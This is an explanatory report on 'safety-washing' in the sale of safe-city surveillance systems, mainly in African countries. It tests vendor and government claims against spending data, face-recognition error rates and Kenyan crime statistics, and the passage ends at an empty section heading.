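# Safety-washing in the sale of surveillance AI to security forces under development and smart-city programmes

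## What is sold as a "safe city", who buys it, and what safety-washing means

Technology companies use the term "safe city" for a package of street cameras, software that analyses the footage, and a police control room. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and the US company Honeywell both sell them under this name. Governments usually present the purchase as public safety, modernisation or urban development. Researchers and rights groups dispute that description, because many buyers have few rules on what their police may do with the cameras and little proof that the cameras reduce crime.

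Guinea's purchase is typical. The news site Imedias reported in *Guinea Safe City* that the government signed a €50 million framework agreement, with Chinese finance and Huawei as the contractor. The planning minister, Ismaël Nabé, presented the project as necessary for prosperity because citizens and investments both need security. The package combines cameras that can identify people by their faces and analyse their behaviour, a command centre that can alert the police in real time, and a traffic-control system to ease congestion on the main roads of the capital, Conakry. The former US ambassador David Shinn (2026) reported in *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa* that Guinea had obtained a loan from China's Export-Import Bank for 324 sites in eight cities, officially for public security, emergency response, urban planning and governance.

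### Smart city, safe city, command centre

A smart city is a wider programme of connected urban services that can include a safe city. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists traffic management, energy-efficient buildings, waste and water systems and health care among the components of a smart city, alongside face recognition and urban monitoring. *Safety and regulating risks*, from the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, describes an example in Ghana, where the government is installing cameras with Huawei's face recognition around Accra, in the regional capitals and at ports of entry as part of a comprehensive smart-city project.

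People often use "safe city" and "smart city" interchangeably. Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* treats them as synonyms, and IDS uses "smart city surveillance" for systems that Huawei would call safe cities. A system's list of functions is a better guide to what the buyer gets than the name on the contract. Huawei's descriptions of its safe-city products include cameras, command centres, face and number-plate recognition, crowd monitoring, noise detection, abandoned-object detection and social media monitoring. Some of these functions are used almost entirely to identify people, while others identify nobody.

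The command centre is the room where camera feeds, alerts and databases come together. The databases matter most, because connecting a camera to an identity register may let the police identify the people it records. ADF Magazine, a US military publication about African security, describes software that checks footage against identity registers, driving-licence files and telephone records. Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, call the merged system a "city brain".

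### Weak oversight

Oversight of such a system is weak where the country has no law specific to this kind of surveillance, no independent body, such as a court, that must authorise its use, and no way for people wronged by the system or its operators to seek redress. A constitutional right to privacy does not fill these gaps by itself, because it does not specify how long police may keep a face image or whose approval they need before searching for one.

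IDS published a study of 11 African countries in March 2026, edited by Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi, that found much the same gaps in all of them. Almost none of the countries has dedicated legislation on public cameras, face recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, and the researchers also criticised the absence of independent oversight bodies. ADF Magazine quotes them as finding that all 11 countries fail to give citizens adequate means of obtaining a remedy. The Open Society Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties, funded the study, and several of the people who worked on it are digital-rights advocates. That is a reason to check their reading of how governments use the cameras, though their findings about missing laws are easier to verify.

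An exchange in Belize in November 2026 suggests how the legal gap looks from outside. New police cameras had appeared across Belize City, paid for through the Central American Bank for Economic Integration, a regional development bank. In 7 News Belize's *National Security CEO Explains New Citywide CCTV Camera Rollout* (2026), a reporter asked Francis Usher, the senior official at the security ministry, which law enabled them. Usher replied that officials had looked extensively at privacy and at the use of footage as evidence, and offered to find the exact law, but did not name one. A suitable law may well exist, but he could not cite it even though the cameras were already up.

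### Safety-washing and its three tests

Safety-washing, as a working definition, means presenting a surveillance purchase as public safety or development without evidence of that benefit or safeguards to match. The word also has a use in AI research, where critics apply it to work that carries a safety label but mainly makes AI systems more capable. For surveillance purchases, the definition comes down to three tests:

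1. The public justification for the purchase is safety or development.
2. Neither evidence nor matching safeguards support that justification.
3. The functions in the contract go beyond the stated aim.

A purchase counts as safety-washing if it meets all three conditions. One that doesn't may still deserve criticism on other grounds.

Nearly every safe city meets the test of justification, because its name presents it as a safety measure. A government that buys phone-hacking software in secret and never mentions it does not meet the test, and neither would a ministry that openly bought cameras to watch opposition rallies. Either purchase could do more harm than a badly regulated safe city, but the definition covers only purchases that are misdescribed, so harm has to be assessed separately.

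The test of support is harder to apply because it covers both evidence and safeguards. Evidence means figures that an outsider can check, such as crime before and after installation in streets with the cameras and in similar streets without them. Safeguards "match" when they are in proportion to what the system can do, so a camera that counts cars needs fewer than one that identifies pedestrians. For more intrusive systems, the IDS recommendations are a reasonable standard. They include a law on who may collect the data and under what conditions, a court warrant in advance, limits on how long suppliers keep data, and an oversight body, independent of government and police, that publishes reports. A city that has just installed face recognition cannot yet have any results, but if a judge must approve each entry on the watch list (the set of faces or number plates that the system is to look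 for) and a regulator audits the searches, the purchase has matching safeguards and is not safety-washing. A city with solid crime results and no safeguards also escapes the label, which is an uncomfortable consequence of the definition because its residents would still have reason to worry.

IDS found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime in the countries it studied, and it found that none of those countries had an adequate legal framework.

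The test of scope compares the contract with the stated aim. Traffic control requires cameras that count vehicles and perhaps read number plates, but it does not require face recognition. If Guinea had justified its project only by Conakry's traffic, the face recognition and behaviour analysis would clearly have exceeded that aim. But the official purposes include public security, which can cover almost any function. A government can always escape the test by stating its aim broadly enough. The test works only when someone asks which crimes a function is meant to address, where, and how it would help.

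Wakabi doubts the security rationale in Senegal and Zambia because both have spent heavily despite a relatively low threat from terrorism, according to *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, an interview with CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil-society groups. The institute's press text, which the news agency IPS carried as *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa*, goes further, stating that neither country has a terrorist threat or serious crime challenges. Wakabi's milder claim is easier to defend, but a government could still answer that it bought the cameras to fight ordinary street crime or to keep the terrorist threat low, and the low threat would not refute either answer.

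Function creep is the spread of a system, after installation, from its stated purpose to others, such as from traffic control to tracking protesters. It can happen even when everyone involved described the purchase honestly when the contract was signed. The scope test does not cover function creep, because it concerns what the government bought.

Guinea's project meets the test of justification. The question of support was still open at the signing, when Imedias reported that the authorities promised a transparent system and civil society was waiting for concrete guarantees. The answer on scope depends on how broadly "public security" is defined. It would be premature to call the project safety-washing on this evidence.

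### How much governments have bought

Most of the commonly cited figures come from two studies, which count different things. The older, CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019) by Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin, identified 73 Huawei agreements in 52 countries. It used open sources in English and Chinese up to September 2019, including Huawei's promotional material, government websites, news reports and two existing databases. An agreement counted if it explicitly mentioned a safe city or included at least one of the security functions on Huawei's list. Smart-city work on public Wi-Fi, congestion or energy counted only if it also included such a function.

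Of these agreements, 71% were in countries that Freedom House, a US organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties, rated "partly free" (44%) or "not free" (27%) on average between 2009 and 2018. This is a share of agreements, so a country with several counts more than once. Many of the world's countries fall into those two categories, and without knowing how many, we can't tell whether Huawei's customers are unusually unfree. Hillman and McCalpin observed that income seemed to predict a purchase about as strongly as freedom did, since 71% of the agreements were also in middle-income countries. Asia and sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 59% of the agreements.

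The number 73 doesn't measure installed equipment either. It includes memoranda of understanding, which are often non-binding, and a single agreement could cover a whole country, one neighbourhood or a private commercial development. Newer counts have the same problem. Shinn reports at least 26 African countries with Chinese safe-city systems, but that figure includes planned and stalled projects as well as working ones. CSIS listed nine African countries that were using Chinese-backed systems.

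In a March 2026 study of face recognition and number-plate tracking in public spaces, IDS put the 11 governments' spending at $2 billion or more. The systems had been in place for five to ten years, so this is a cumulative total rather than an annual budget. The breakdown below comes from *Nigeria leads Africa's $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026).

| Country | Known spending (US$ million) | Smart cameras |
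|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | not specified |
| Algeria | not specified | 5,000 |
| Rwanda | not specified | 849 |

The nine sums add up to about $1.93 billion, less than the $2 billion in the press text and the $2.1 billion in Ozibo's headline. They are not prices for comparable goods. Senegal's spending comes to roughly $334,000 per camera and Egypt's to less than $10,000, and differences between the cameras could not explain that gap. Presumably, either some totals include command centres, networks and years of maintenance that others don't, or some of the accounts leave out a great deal.

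The researchers regard their total as a minimum. Governments often keep surveillance spending secret, and the study covered only 11 of Africa's 55 countries. It found no figures for Algeria or Rwanda, and the public accounts of the other nine were incomplete. *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), also from the Institute of Development Studies, supports their view. It reported that Ghana and Morocco, neither of which is among the 11, had each spent more than $250 million on Chinese safe cities. It also gave a figure of over $250 million for Zambia, compared with $210 million in the 2026 table. Revisions of that size suggest that the country figures are rough estimates.

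The $1 billion a year in the 2023 title covers five countries (Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia) and every kind of digital surveillance, including spyware, internet interception and social-media monitoring. It is therefore not comparable with the 2026 total. Under that wider definition, Nigeria alone had spent at least $2.7 billion, nearly six times its figure for smart-city systems.

### Suppliers and buyers

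Hillman and McCalpin's count for CSIS covers only Huawei, and the 2026 IDS study set out to map Chinese AI surveillance. So neither can show what share of the world's safe cities China supplies, or whether governments with weak oversight prefer Chinese sellers. Hillman and McCalpin noted that many Western countries were using similar technology from Huawei's competitors.

Chinese companies supplied all 11 African countries in the IDS material. South Korea and Russia each supplied three, the United Arab Emirates two, and the United States, Israel, France, Spain, Iran and Japan one each, so several governments bought from more than one source. These counts treat a supplier with a single small contract the same as one that built a national system. The researchers attribute the vast majority of the smart-city surveillance products in use across Africa to Chinese firms, which typically sell them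 as a bundle. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes the pattern, in which a Chinese state bank lends on soft terms and the loan pays for cameras from the manufacturer Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services.

The 2023 supply study shows how much that ranking depends on the type of technology. Its researchers reviewed more than 2,400 procurement records, according to Privacy International's *Five African countries spend over $1 billion a year on surveillance*. Chinese companies dominated the surveillance of public space, although Egypt had adopted Honeywell's safe-city package. Germany, Italy and Israel were the main exporters of software for hacking mobile phones, and US and British firms led in social-media surveillance. The same three tests apply to a Honeywell system in Cairo and a Huawei system in Conakry, but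 a count that starts from Chinese companies will miss the Honeywell system.

Why governments buy these systems has been studied less than why companies sell them. *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, points to the availability and price of Chinese systems and to the hope that they will make up for missing infrastructure and address local security threats. These motives fit the income pattern that Hillman and McCalpin found. A government with these motives may believe its own safety claim, but the claim can still meet the three tests, which do not require bad faith. Governments do not always buy what they are offered, and Malawi, one of the five countries in the 2023 study, turned down a safe-city package from Chinese companies.

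## How the systems turn camera footage into police alerts

Face recognition produces an alert by comparing a picture from a street camera with one that the police already hold on a watch list. The software calculates how similar the two faces are and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold that the operator has chosen. An alert does not establish the person's identity. How often alerts are wrong depends heavily on the threshold and on how many of the people walking past are on the watch list.

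Tony Roberts, who co-edited the IDS study of 11 African countries, said his team had seen no effort in any of those countries to measure whether the systems work, ADF reported. Most usable figures come from Britain, where police forces publish more data.

### From a passing face to an alert

On 18 March 2026 the Metropolitan Police ran live face recognition for five and a quarter hours on the High Road in Wood Green, London. Its log of every such operation, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists an estimated 31,360 faces seen that day.

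The camera sends frames to a computer, where a detection program finds the faces in each one. It locates points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and scales each face to a standard position and size. This stage may fail if someone is looking down at a phone or walking behind a taller person.

A neural network then converts the cropped face into a vector, an ordered list of often several hundred numbers. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features such as the length of a nose. Engineers train the network on large collections of photographs, with many of each person, until pictures of the same person produce vectors that are closer together than those of different people. The police run the watch-list photographs through the same network beforehand, so the system already has a vector for each.

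A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The closer *s* is to 1, the more alike the faces are. The Wood Green watch list had 17,338 entries, so the system had to make 17,338 comparisons for each face and about 544 million for the day's crowd.

The threshold is the lowest score that produces an alert. London's police set it at 0.64, so the system shows an officer the two pictures if a face scores 0.65 against its nearest match, but not if it scores 0.63. The score is not a probability, so 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the match is right. Suppliers use different scales. According to Computer Weekly, the scale used by the Japanese company NEC, whose software London's police use, runs from 0 to 1. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* lists tests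 for the Israeli supplier Corsight at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63.

At the Metropolitan Police, trained officers review every alert before deciding whether to act, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The system raised 22 alerts at Wood Green, of which the police classed 20 as true and two as false. They made ten arrests, recorded one other outcome and took no action on 11 alerts, at least nine of them true. Officer review is the force's rule rather than part of the software, so another buyer could send alerts straight to patrols.

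Police can also search for a face after the event, which they call retrospective face recognition. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, reports that British police did this 252,798 times in 2024. According to the Home Office (2025), Britain's interior ministry, an operator compares an image from a street camera, phone or doorbell with photographs taken on arrest, and passes any match to an investigator, who checks it against the other evidence.

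A retrospective search may have no threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) writes the rate at which searches miss an enrolled person as FNIR(N, R, T), where N is the number of people enrolled, R the number of candidates examined and T the threshold. When T is zero, the software returns the R most similar faces however weak the likeness, so the top result will be someone else if the culprit's photograph is not in the database.

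### Why a small error rate can produce mostly false alerts

Suppose 100,000 faces pass a city's cameras in a day, and 100 of them belong to people on the watch list. If the system flags 90% of the listed people and 0.1% of everyone else, it raises 90 true alerts and about 100 false ones (0.1% of 99,900). An officer who stops everyone it flags will stop the wrong person slightly more than half the time.

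If only ten listed people pass, the same system with the same settings raises nine true alerts and still about 100 false ones. Roughly 92% of its alerts are now wrong, although the software is no less accurate than before. The general formula for the share of alerts that are true is

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

where *p* is the proportion of passers-by who are on the list, *t* the proportion of listed people whom the system catches and *f* the proportion of others whom it wrongly flags. When *p* is very small, *f* has to be smaller still or false alerts will outnumber true ones.

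Operators can lower *f* by raising the threshold, but they will miss more of the people they are looking for. The rates in this table are invented to show the trade-off.

| Threshold | Listed people caught | Others flagged | True and false alerts, 100 listed people present | True and false alerts, 10 listed people present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 95 true, 999 false | 9 or 10 true, 1,000 false |
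| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 90 true, 100 false | 9 true, 100 false |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 80 true, 10 false | 8 true, 10 false |

When 100 listed people are present, moving from the middle setting to the high one means about 90 fewer people are wrongly stopped, but the system misses ten more of the listed people. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on who is on the list. A force looking for a kidnapper might reasonably accept many false alerts, but one looking for people with unpaid fines should not.

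In a trial at London railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The campaign group called the results laughable. One false alert in 330,000 scans is an excellent false-alert rate. The totals do not show whether the trial found nobody because few people on the watchlist used those stations or because the system missed them.

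Police may also have reason to prefer a loose setting. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that British forces successfully lobbied to keep a system known to be biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. That system was retrospective, but anyone who judges a live system by the number of leads it produces has the same incentive.

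### What tests have measured

NIST runs the best-known tests of face recognition. In its one-to-one tests, software compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. In its one-to-many tests, software searches for one face among many, which is much closer to what a watch list requires.

The one-to-many results are very good. NEC's software missed only 0.15% of enrolled people at a false positive rate of 0.1%, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The middle setting in the table has the same false positive rate but far more misses. In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in NIST's largest search, against 12 million identities, and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement does not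 give the error rates.

A system that does well in these tests can still produce too many false alerts in a crowd. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* explains that in one experiment NIST sets the threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people who are not enrolled return a match. This is a sensible way to compare products, but at that rate a crowd of 100,000 would produce about 300 false alerts.

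One-to-one figures are even easier to misread. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on an algorithm that ranked somewhat above the middle of a field of more than 350. It missed 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs when the false match rate was one in a million. That rate applies to a single comparison, and a face checked against a watch list of 18,000 people goes through 18,000 comparisons. If each carried that risk independently, about 1.8% of innocent passers-by would trigger an alert, or about 1,800 in a crowd of 100,000. Street surveillance therefore needs a much stricter threshold than the one that suffices at a passport gate.

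The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested software in conditions closer to those on the street. It found that NEC's software, at a threshold of 0.6, falsely matched one person in 6,000 against a watch list of 10,000, according to Computer Weekly. That implies about one false match per 60 million comparisons.

London's false positive rate has been lower than the laboratory's. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, a false positive rate of 0.0003%. The force scanned more than three million faces, which at the laboratory's rate would have produced at least 500 false alerts instead of ten. The 2026 log shows 13 confirmed false alerts between January and early September. The threshold may explain part of the difference. POST gives it as 0.6, but it is 0.64 throughout the 2026 log. Another reason is probably that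 many faces in a street are too small or turned too far away to score highly against any photograph. If so, the system will also miss more of the people it is meant to find.

The alert log does not record people on the watchlist who walked past a camera without triggering an alert, because the police would need to know who they were to record them. Field records can therefore show how often alerts are wrong, but only a test with volunteers whose identities are known in advance can measure how often the system misses someone on the list.

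The main difference between NIST's tests and field conditions is the images. NIST uses passport, mugshot, border-crossing and webcam photographs, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*. Biometric Update's *NIST report reveals the difficulties of identifying faces in video images* explains that many faces in video are small, unevenly lit or turned away, and that an older NIST study limited its galleries to 48,000 images for this reason. Software has improved a great deal since then, but a badly placed camera still limits what it can do.

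Facial recognition error rates differ between demographic groups. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that these gaps persisted in September 2026. The widest gap in the British evidence comes from the Police National Database, which forces use for retrospective searches. Quinn reported in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that the NPL measured a false positive rate there of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

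The live results are harder to interpret. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of London's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people, and that the police called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases do prove little, and a fair comparison would also need the ethnic make-up of the crowds and of the watch list. The threshold setting matters too. The NPL found no statistically significant differences between groups for Corsight's software at thresholds of 55 and 63. It also tested a threshold of 50, but the published summary includes no such finding for that setting.

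Installed software may be much older than the software at the top of NIST's rankings. The database with the large racial gaps was running a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Many African safe-city systems are about as old as that version, or older. Unless their contracts include updates, a supplier's latest test result is weak evidence of how well those systems perform.

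### Number plates and population registers

Number-plate recognition begins in the same way, with software that finds the plate in the frame and straightens it. The software then converts the characters to text and searches a watch list for an identical string, so it needs no similarity score. Plates are much easier to read than faces because they have standard lettering and always face outwards. Typical errors are confusing an 8 with a B and failing to detect that a plate has been copied from another car. Even a correct reading identifies only the vehicle, not its driver.

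Plate readers commonly store every plate with the time and place, whether or not it is on a watchlist. After a few weeks, the records show where a car is parked overnight and which addresses it visits regularly. Police can later search them for someone they had no interest in when the camera recorded the plate. ADF reports that Nigeria's smart cameras recognise both plates and faces.

Police who can query the vehicle register can match a plate number to a name. If the register also holds a national identity number, they may be able to use it to find a driving licence, an address or a telephone account. These are ordinary database queries and need no AI. ADF reports that software can check footage against such registers, but it does not name a country where police have connected them all.

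Because a face contains no number to look up, the police have to link faces to the register by running its photographs through the face-matching network. The whole register can then serve as a watch list. Heidi Swart, an independent researcher and journalist, told ADF that the data stored from such a system can give an accurate map of a person's movements over time.

A longer list also means more errors. At the NPL's rate of one false match in 60 million comparisons, about one in five searches of a list of 12 million people would return a false match. Most passers-by would be in a national register, so the software would usually rank the right person first. People missing from the register, such as foreigners and citizens who never registered, face the greatest risk, because any match for them must be somebody else.

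### Searching video by description

Camera makers have recently added AI models that connect images with language. Hikvision describes three generations of its search tools. With the oldest, an operator draws a box on the screen to find objects that entered that area. The next retrieves all the video of a chosen object with one click, and the newest, AcuSeek, searches using a written description.

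Hikvision launched its AcuSeek search tool on a video recorder in June 2025, with sample searches such as "white van" and "person wearing a hat and black clothing" (Hikvision, 2025). Three months later it added AcuSeek to HikCentral Professional, a platform for managing whole networks of cameras (Hikvision, 2025). Its competitor Dahua sells a similar tool called WizSeek (Dahua Technology, *Constant Evolution for the Intelligent AIoT Future*, 2025).

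These systems generally work much like face matching. Engineers train a model on pictures paired with written descriptions, so that it gives a picture and a matching phrase vectors that are close together. Dahua Technology calls this alignment between images and natural language. The system makes vectors for the people, vehicles and objects in the recordings. When an operator types a phrase, the system converts it into a vector too and returns the pictures with the nearest vectors. The operator can therefore search for "child carrying a backpack" even if nobody programmed that category beforehand.

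Hikvision says its method significantly lowers false detections but gives no figure. Even a correct description can fit hundreds of people. A search for a hat and black clothing gives the police a list of possible matches, not an identity. It may still let them follow one person from camera to camera without face recognition, so a law that regulates only face recognition could fail to cover it.

An operator can also type a description into Dahua's system, which raises an alarm when live video matches it. This requires no coding or custom development. A city could use the function to detect a lorry blocking a bus lane, and could presumably also try to detect people holding banners.

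A written summary of a day's footage needs one more stage. A vision model describes each clip in words, and a large language model condenses the descriptions or answers questions about them. If the vision model mistakes a phone for a weapon, the language model will repeat the mistake in fluent prose, and an officer who reads only the summary will have no reason to doubt it. Dahua has a separate series of models for language and interaction, but its announcement does not list summaries as a feature.

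Most police functions require none of these models.

| Function | What does the work | General-purpose vision or language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting vehicles, detecting intruders | Object detector | Not needed |
| Face watch list | Face detector and face-matching network | Not needed |
| Number-plate alerts | Character reader and text look-up | Not needed |
| Links to registers | Database queries, with face matching where the link is a photograph | Not needed |
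| Search by typed description | Model trained on pictures and text | Needed |
| Alarms defined by a typed sentence | Model trained on pictures and text | Needed |
| Written summaries of footage | Vision model for the descriptions, language model for the text | Needed |

Even when a system needs such a model, the model doesn't have to come from an outside AI developer. Hikvision describes its Guanlan models as proprietary, and Dahua markets Xinghan as its own.

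### How one camera comes to serve several purposes

A traffic camera and a police camera can be the same device, because software determines what happens to the picture. One program may count cars, while another reads their plates and a third detects faces on the pavement. Hikvision sells a single product, AcuSeek, for all of these uses. In its launch announcement, the company proposes using AcuSeek to search for a black SUV to assist an investigation, scooters on roads closed to them, and residents' lost pets.

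Function creep can therefore happen without any new equipment in the street. A city might install plate readers to charge drivers for entering the centre, and check each plate against a list of those who have paid. If the police then add the plates of twenty opposition organisers, the same cameras and software will report where the organisers drive. Connecting the system to the telephone register would add the organisers' phone numbers. According to the IDS researchers, governments have used such systems to monitor political opponents, journalists and activists.

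A camera's position and resolution set some limits on what its footage can be used for. A camera that points down at number plates may capture only the tops of pedestrians' heads, and one that covers a whole junction may record too few pixels of each face. Dahua advertises that its models can detect targets as small as 20 by 20 pixels, but detecting a person takes much less detail than telling one person from another. A buyer who wanted only traffic data could choose cameras and positions that make face recognition impractical, or have the software discard the images after counting the vehicles. If high-resolution cameras are installed at head height and the footage is stored centrally, it can still be used for other purposes, including face recognition.

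To tell which of these uses is active, an inspector needs access to the command centre's records of which functions are switched on, who added each entry to the watch list, which databases the system can query and how long it keeps the results. Looking at the cameras alone is not enough.

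## What sellers promise and whether crime falls

Companies and governments usually justify safe-city programmes as ways to reduce crime and terrorism, manage traffic as cities grow, attract investment, or protect women. The best research finds that street cameras reduce crime by about 13% on average. Sellers have claimed reductions several times as large, and police figures from Kenya, their best-known example, only partly support their claims.

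### Four justifications

Kenya bought its system mainly to fight crime and terrorism. In 2013 the Islamist group al-Shabaab killed 69 people at the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi. The government later installed 1,800 cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa, partly in response to al-Shabaab's attacks, according to Nation's *Kilifi leads in murders while Nairobi has most crimes, police report says*. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* (Jili, 2022) cites Westgate as an example of the national-security arguments that help sell such systems.

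Traffic and urban growth are a second selling point. Nairobi's video network also monitors congestion, according to Engineering News' *Safe city systems to support smart city development in Africa*. A city can test this benefit fairly easily by measuring journey times, and can get most of the benefit from cameras that don't identify people.

At a Huawei summit in Nairobi in October 2016, Shaka Kwach of Safaricom, the Kenyan phone company that built the system with Huawei, said that a safe environment boosts investment and employment, the journalist Gibson reported. Kwach's evidence was a 14% rise in international visitors. That rise covers only the first four months of 2016, when there were 263,284 visitors, compared with 231,038 in the same period a year earlier (China Daily, 2016). Visitor numbers had dropped by 11.1% in 2014 after a series of terrorist attacks, so some recovery was likely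 with or without cameras. The figures also count tourists and other travellers, not investment.

India's Safe City Project is the largest example of the women's-safety argument. After a gang rape and murder in Delhi in December 2012 caused national outrage, the government created the Nirbhaya Fund to pay for women's safety measures. *A woman's place is in a safe city*, from MIT's Data + Feminism Lab, reports that the project covers eight cities and costs about 29 billion rupees, or 68% of the fund. In Bengaluru, Honeywell won the contract to install the system and run it for five years. Security Magazine reported that the system would include face recognition, drones and an app for calling the police.

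Boro, Meissner and Pfeffer studied the key documents that describe the Bengaluru system's purposes and technical capabilities. In the *Journal of Urban Technology*, they identify three themes: gendered notions of safety, the cameras' gaze, and the need for people to engage with the system. They conclude that social and political priorities influence what counts as safety in the project.

Udipta Boro, the lead author, has also done fieldwork in Bengaluru and Chennai. Boro told van den Heuvel in *Do smart cities make us safer?* about algorithms that try to detect SOS gestures or risky situations and then alert the police. He said the police data used to train such systems often over-represent certain social groups, so the software is more likely to flag people who resemble them. He also said there was no clear evidence that more cameras mean less crime.

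A study of documents can show what planners meant by safety, but not whether women in Bengaluru are safer. Police statistics might not show this either, because many women don't report harassment and a successful project could encourage more of them to report it. Repeated surveys of women who use the streets and buses would be a better measure. Street cameras can do little about violence at home.

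### From "smart" to "safe"

The label has changed from "smart city" to "safe city" along with the justification. Privacy International's *From smart cities to safe cities* calls the smart city primarily a marketing concept, but one that still suggests technology could improve residents' lives. The government of Punjab in Pakistan dropped that suggestion and called its project "safe cities". Privacy International's Pakistani partner, the Digital Rights Foundation, objected that most people think of a safe public space as one that welcomes everybody, whereas the project mainly meant more policing.

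Privacy International concedes that the two kinds of project often differ only in name. It worries that the newer name makes it seem normal for a city to spend its technology budget on the police. However, one province is weak evidence of a general trend, and some governments still prefer the older name.

Malawi's telecoms regulator, the Malawi Communications Regulatory Authority (MACRA), has proposed a "Smart City" pilot in Blantyre, the country's commercial capital, to improve public safety, traffic management and emergency response. The equipment would include AI-powered cameras, number-plate recognition, pedestrian and traffic monitoring, and a central command centre, according to ITWeb Africa's *Malawi advances cybersecurity, smart city plans*. The first sites would be two roundabouts, a pedestrian crossing and Limbe Market. *Malawi's Telecoms Regulator Proposes AI Surveillance Network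 for Blantyre* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in late September that MACRA had recommended the cameras after meeting the city assembly.

An earlier smart-city plan from the same regulator was much broader. Nyasa Times' *MACRA plans to undertake countrywide smart city initiative* lists "security management" alongside public Wi-Fi, health, transport, education, electronic waste and city revenue. The 2026 pilot is still called a smart city but has the equipment of a safe city.

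Under the three tests for safety-washing, the Blantyre proposal clearly has a public justification of safety and development. Its scope seems to fit its aims fairly well, since plate readers at roundabouts have an obvious traffic use and the published list does not mention face recognition. It is unclear whether evidence or safeguards support the proposal. The regulator's last surveillance purchase is a reason to ask for both early. According to allAfrica's *Questions Grow Over Malawi's Social Media Monitoring System Amid Oversight Concerns* (2026), the regulator awarded a $1.5 million contract for a social media monitoring system 15 days before installation began and less than eight months before the 2025 general election.

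### Huawei's figures

A Huawei presentation that CSIS examined reports that violent crime in "XX Safe City" fell by 15%, the share of cases solved rose by 45%, and emergency response time dropped from 10 minutes to 4.5. It also reports that citizen satisfaction rose from 60.2% to 98.3%. The presentation doesn't identify the city, the period or the source of the data, so nobody can check these figures. A 15% fall in crime would be close to what independent research has found for cameras elsewhere, but the satisfaction figure is much harder to believe.

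Huawei's claim about Kenya is more useful because it refers to a real place and a public document. In a press release about the 2016 summit, the company said that crime in the areas its system covered fell by 46% between 2014 and 2015, citing the Kenyan police's annual report. Huawei executive Chen Qi gave a figure of "as much as 60%" at the time of the summit, according to IT-Online's *Counting the economic benefit of safe cities* (2016).

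The National Police Service's *Crime Situation Report 2015* (2015) contains crime totals for regions and counties, but not for the streets with cameras. The table's figures come from this report, except Mombasa's 2014 total, which comes from The Standard's *The 2014 national crime statistics*. The figures for the two cities combined and for the rest of Kenya were calculated by adding and subtracting these totals.

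| Area | Reported crimes, 2014 | Reported crimes, 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | 7,288 | 4,383 | −40% |
| Mombasa | 2,946 | 3,194 | +8% |
| The two cities together | 10,234 | 7,577 | −26% |
| Rest of Kenya | 59,142 | 64,913 | +10% |

Nairobi's 40% fall is large and not far from the 46% Huawei claimed, but Huawei's claim also covered Mombasa, where crime rose. The 40% is uncertain too, because The Standard gave Nairobi's 2014 total as 6,732, which would make the fall 35% in Nairobi and 22% for the two cities together. Crime may have fallen by 46% on the streets with cameras, but the source Huawei cited doesn't show it.

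The improvement didn't last either. Reported crimes in Nairobi fell from 7,434 in 2017 to 7,128 in 2018, according to the National Police Service's *Annual Crime Report 2018* (2018). CSIS describes the 2017 total as higher than before the cameras were installed, which is true compared with 2014 but not with 2013, when Nairobi recorded 8,929 crimes. By 2025 the number had reached 9,958, the highest of any Kenyan county, according to official statistics reported in *Revealed* (Gumbihi, 2026). The city's population has grown since 2013, so the increase per resident is smaller than the increase in the total.

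### Why a before-and-after comparison cannot show cause

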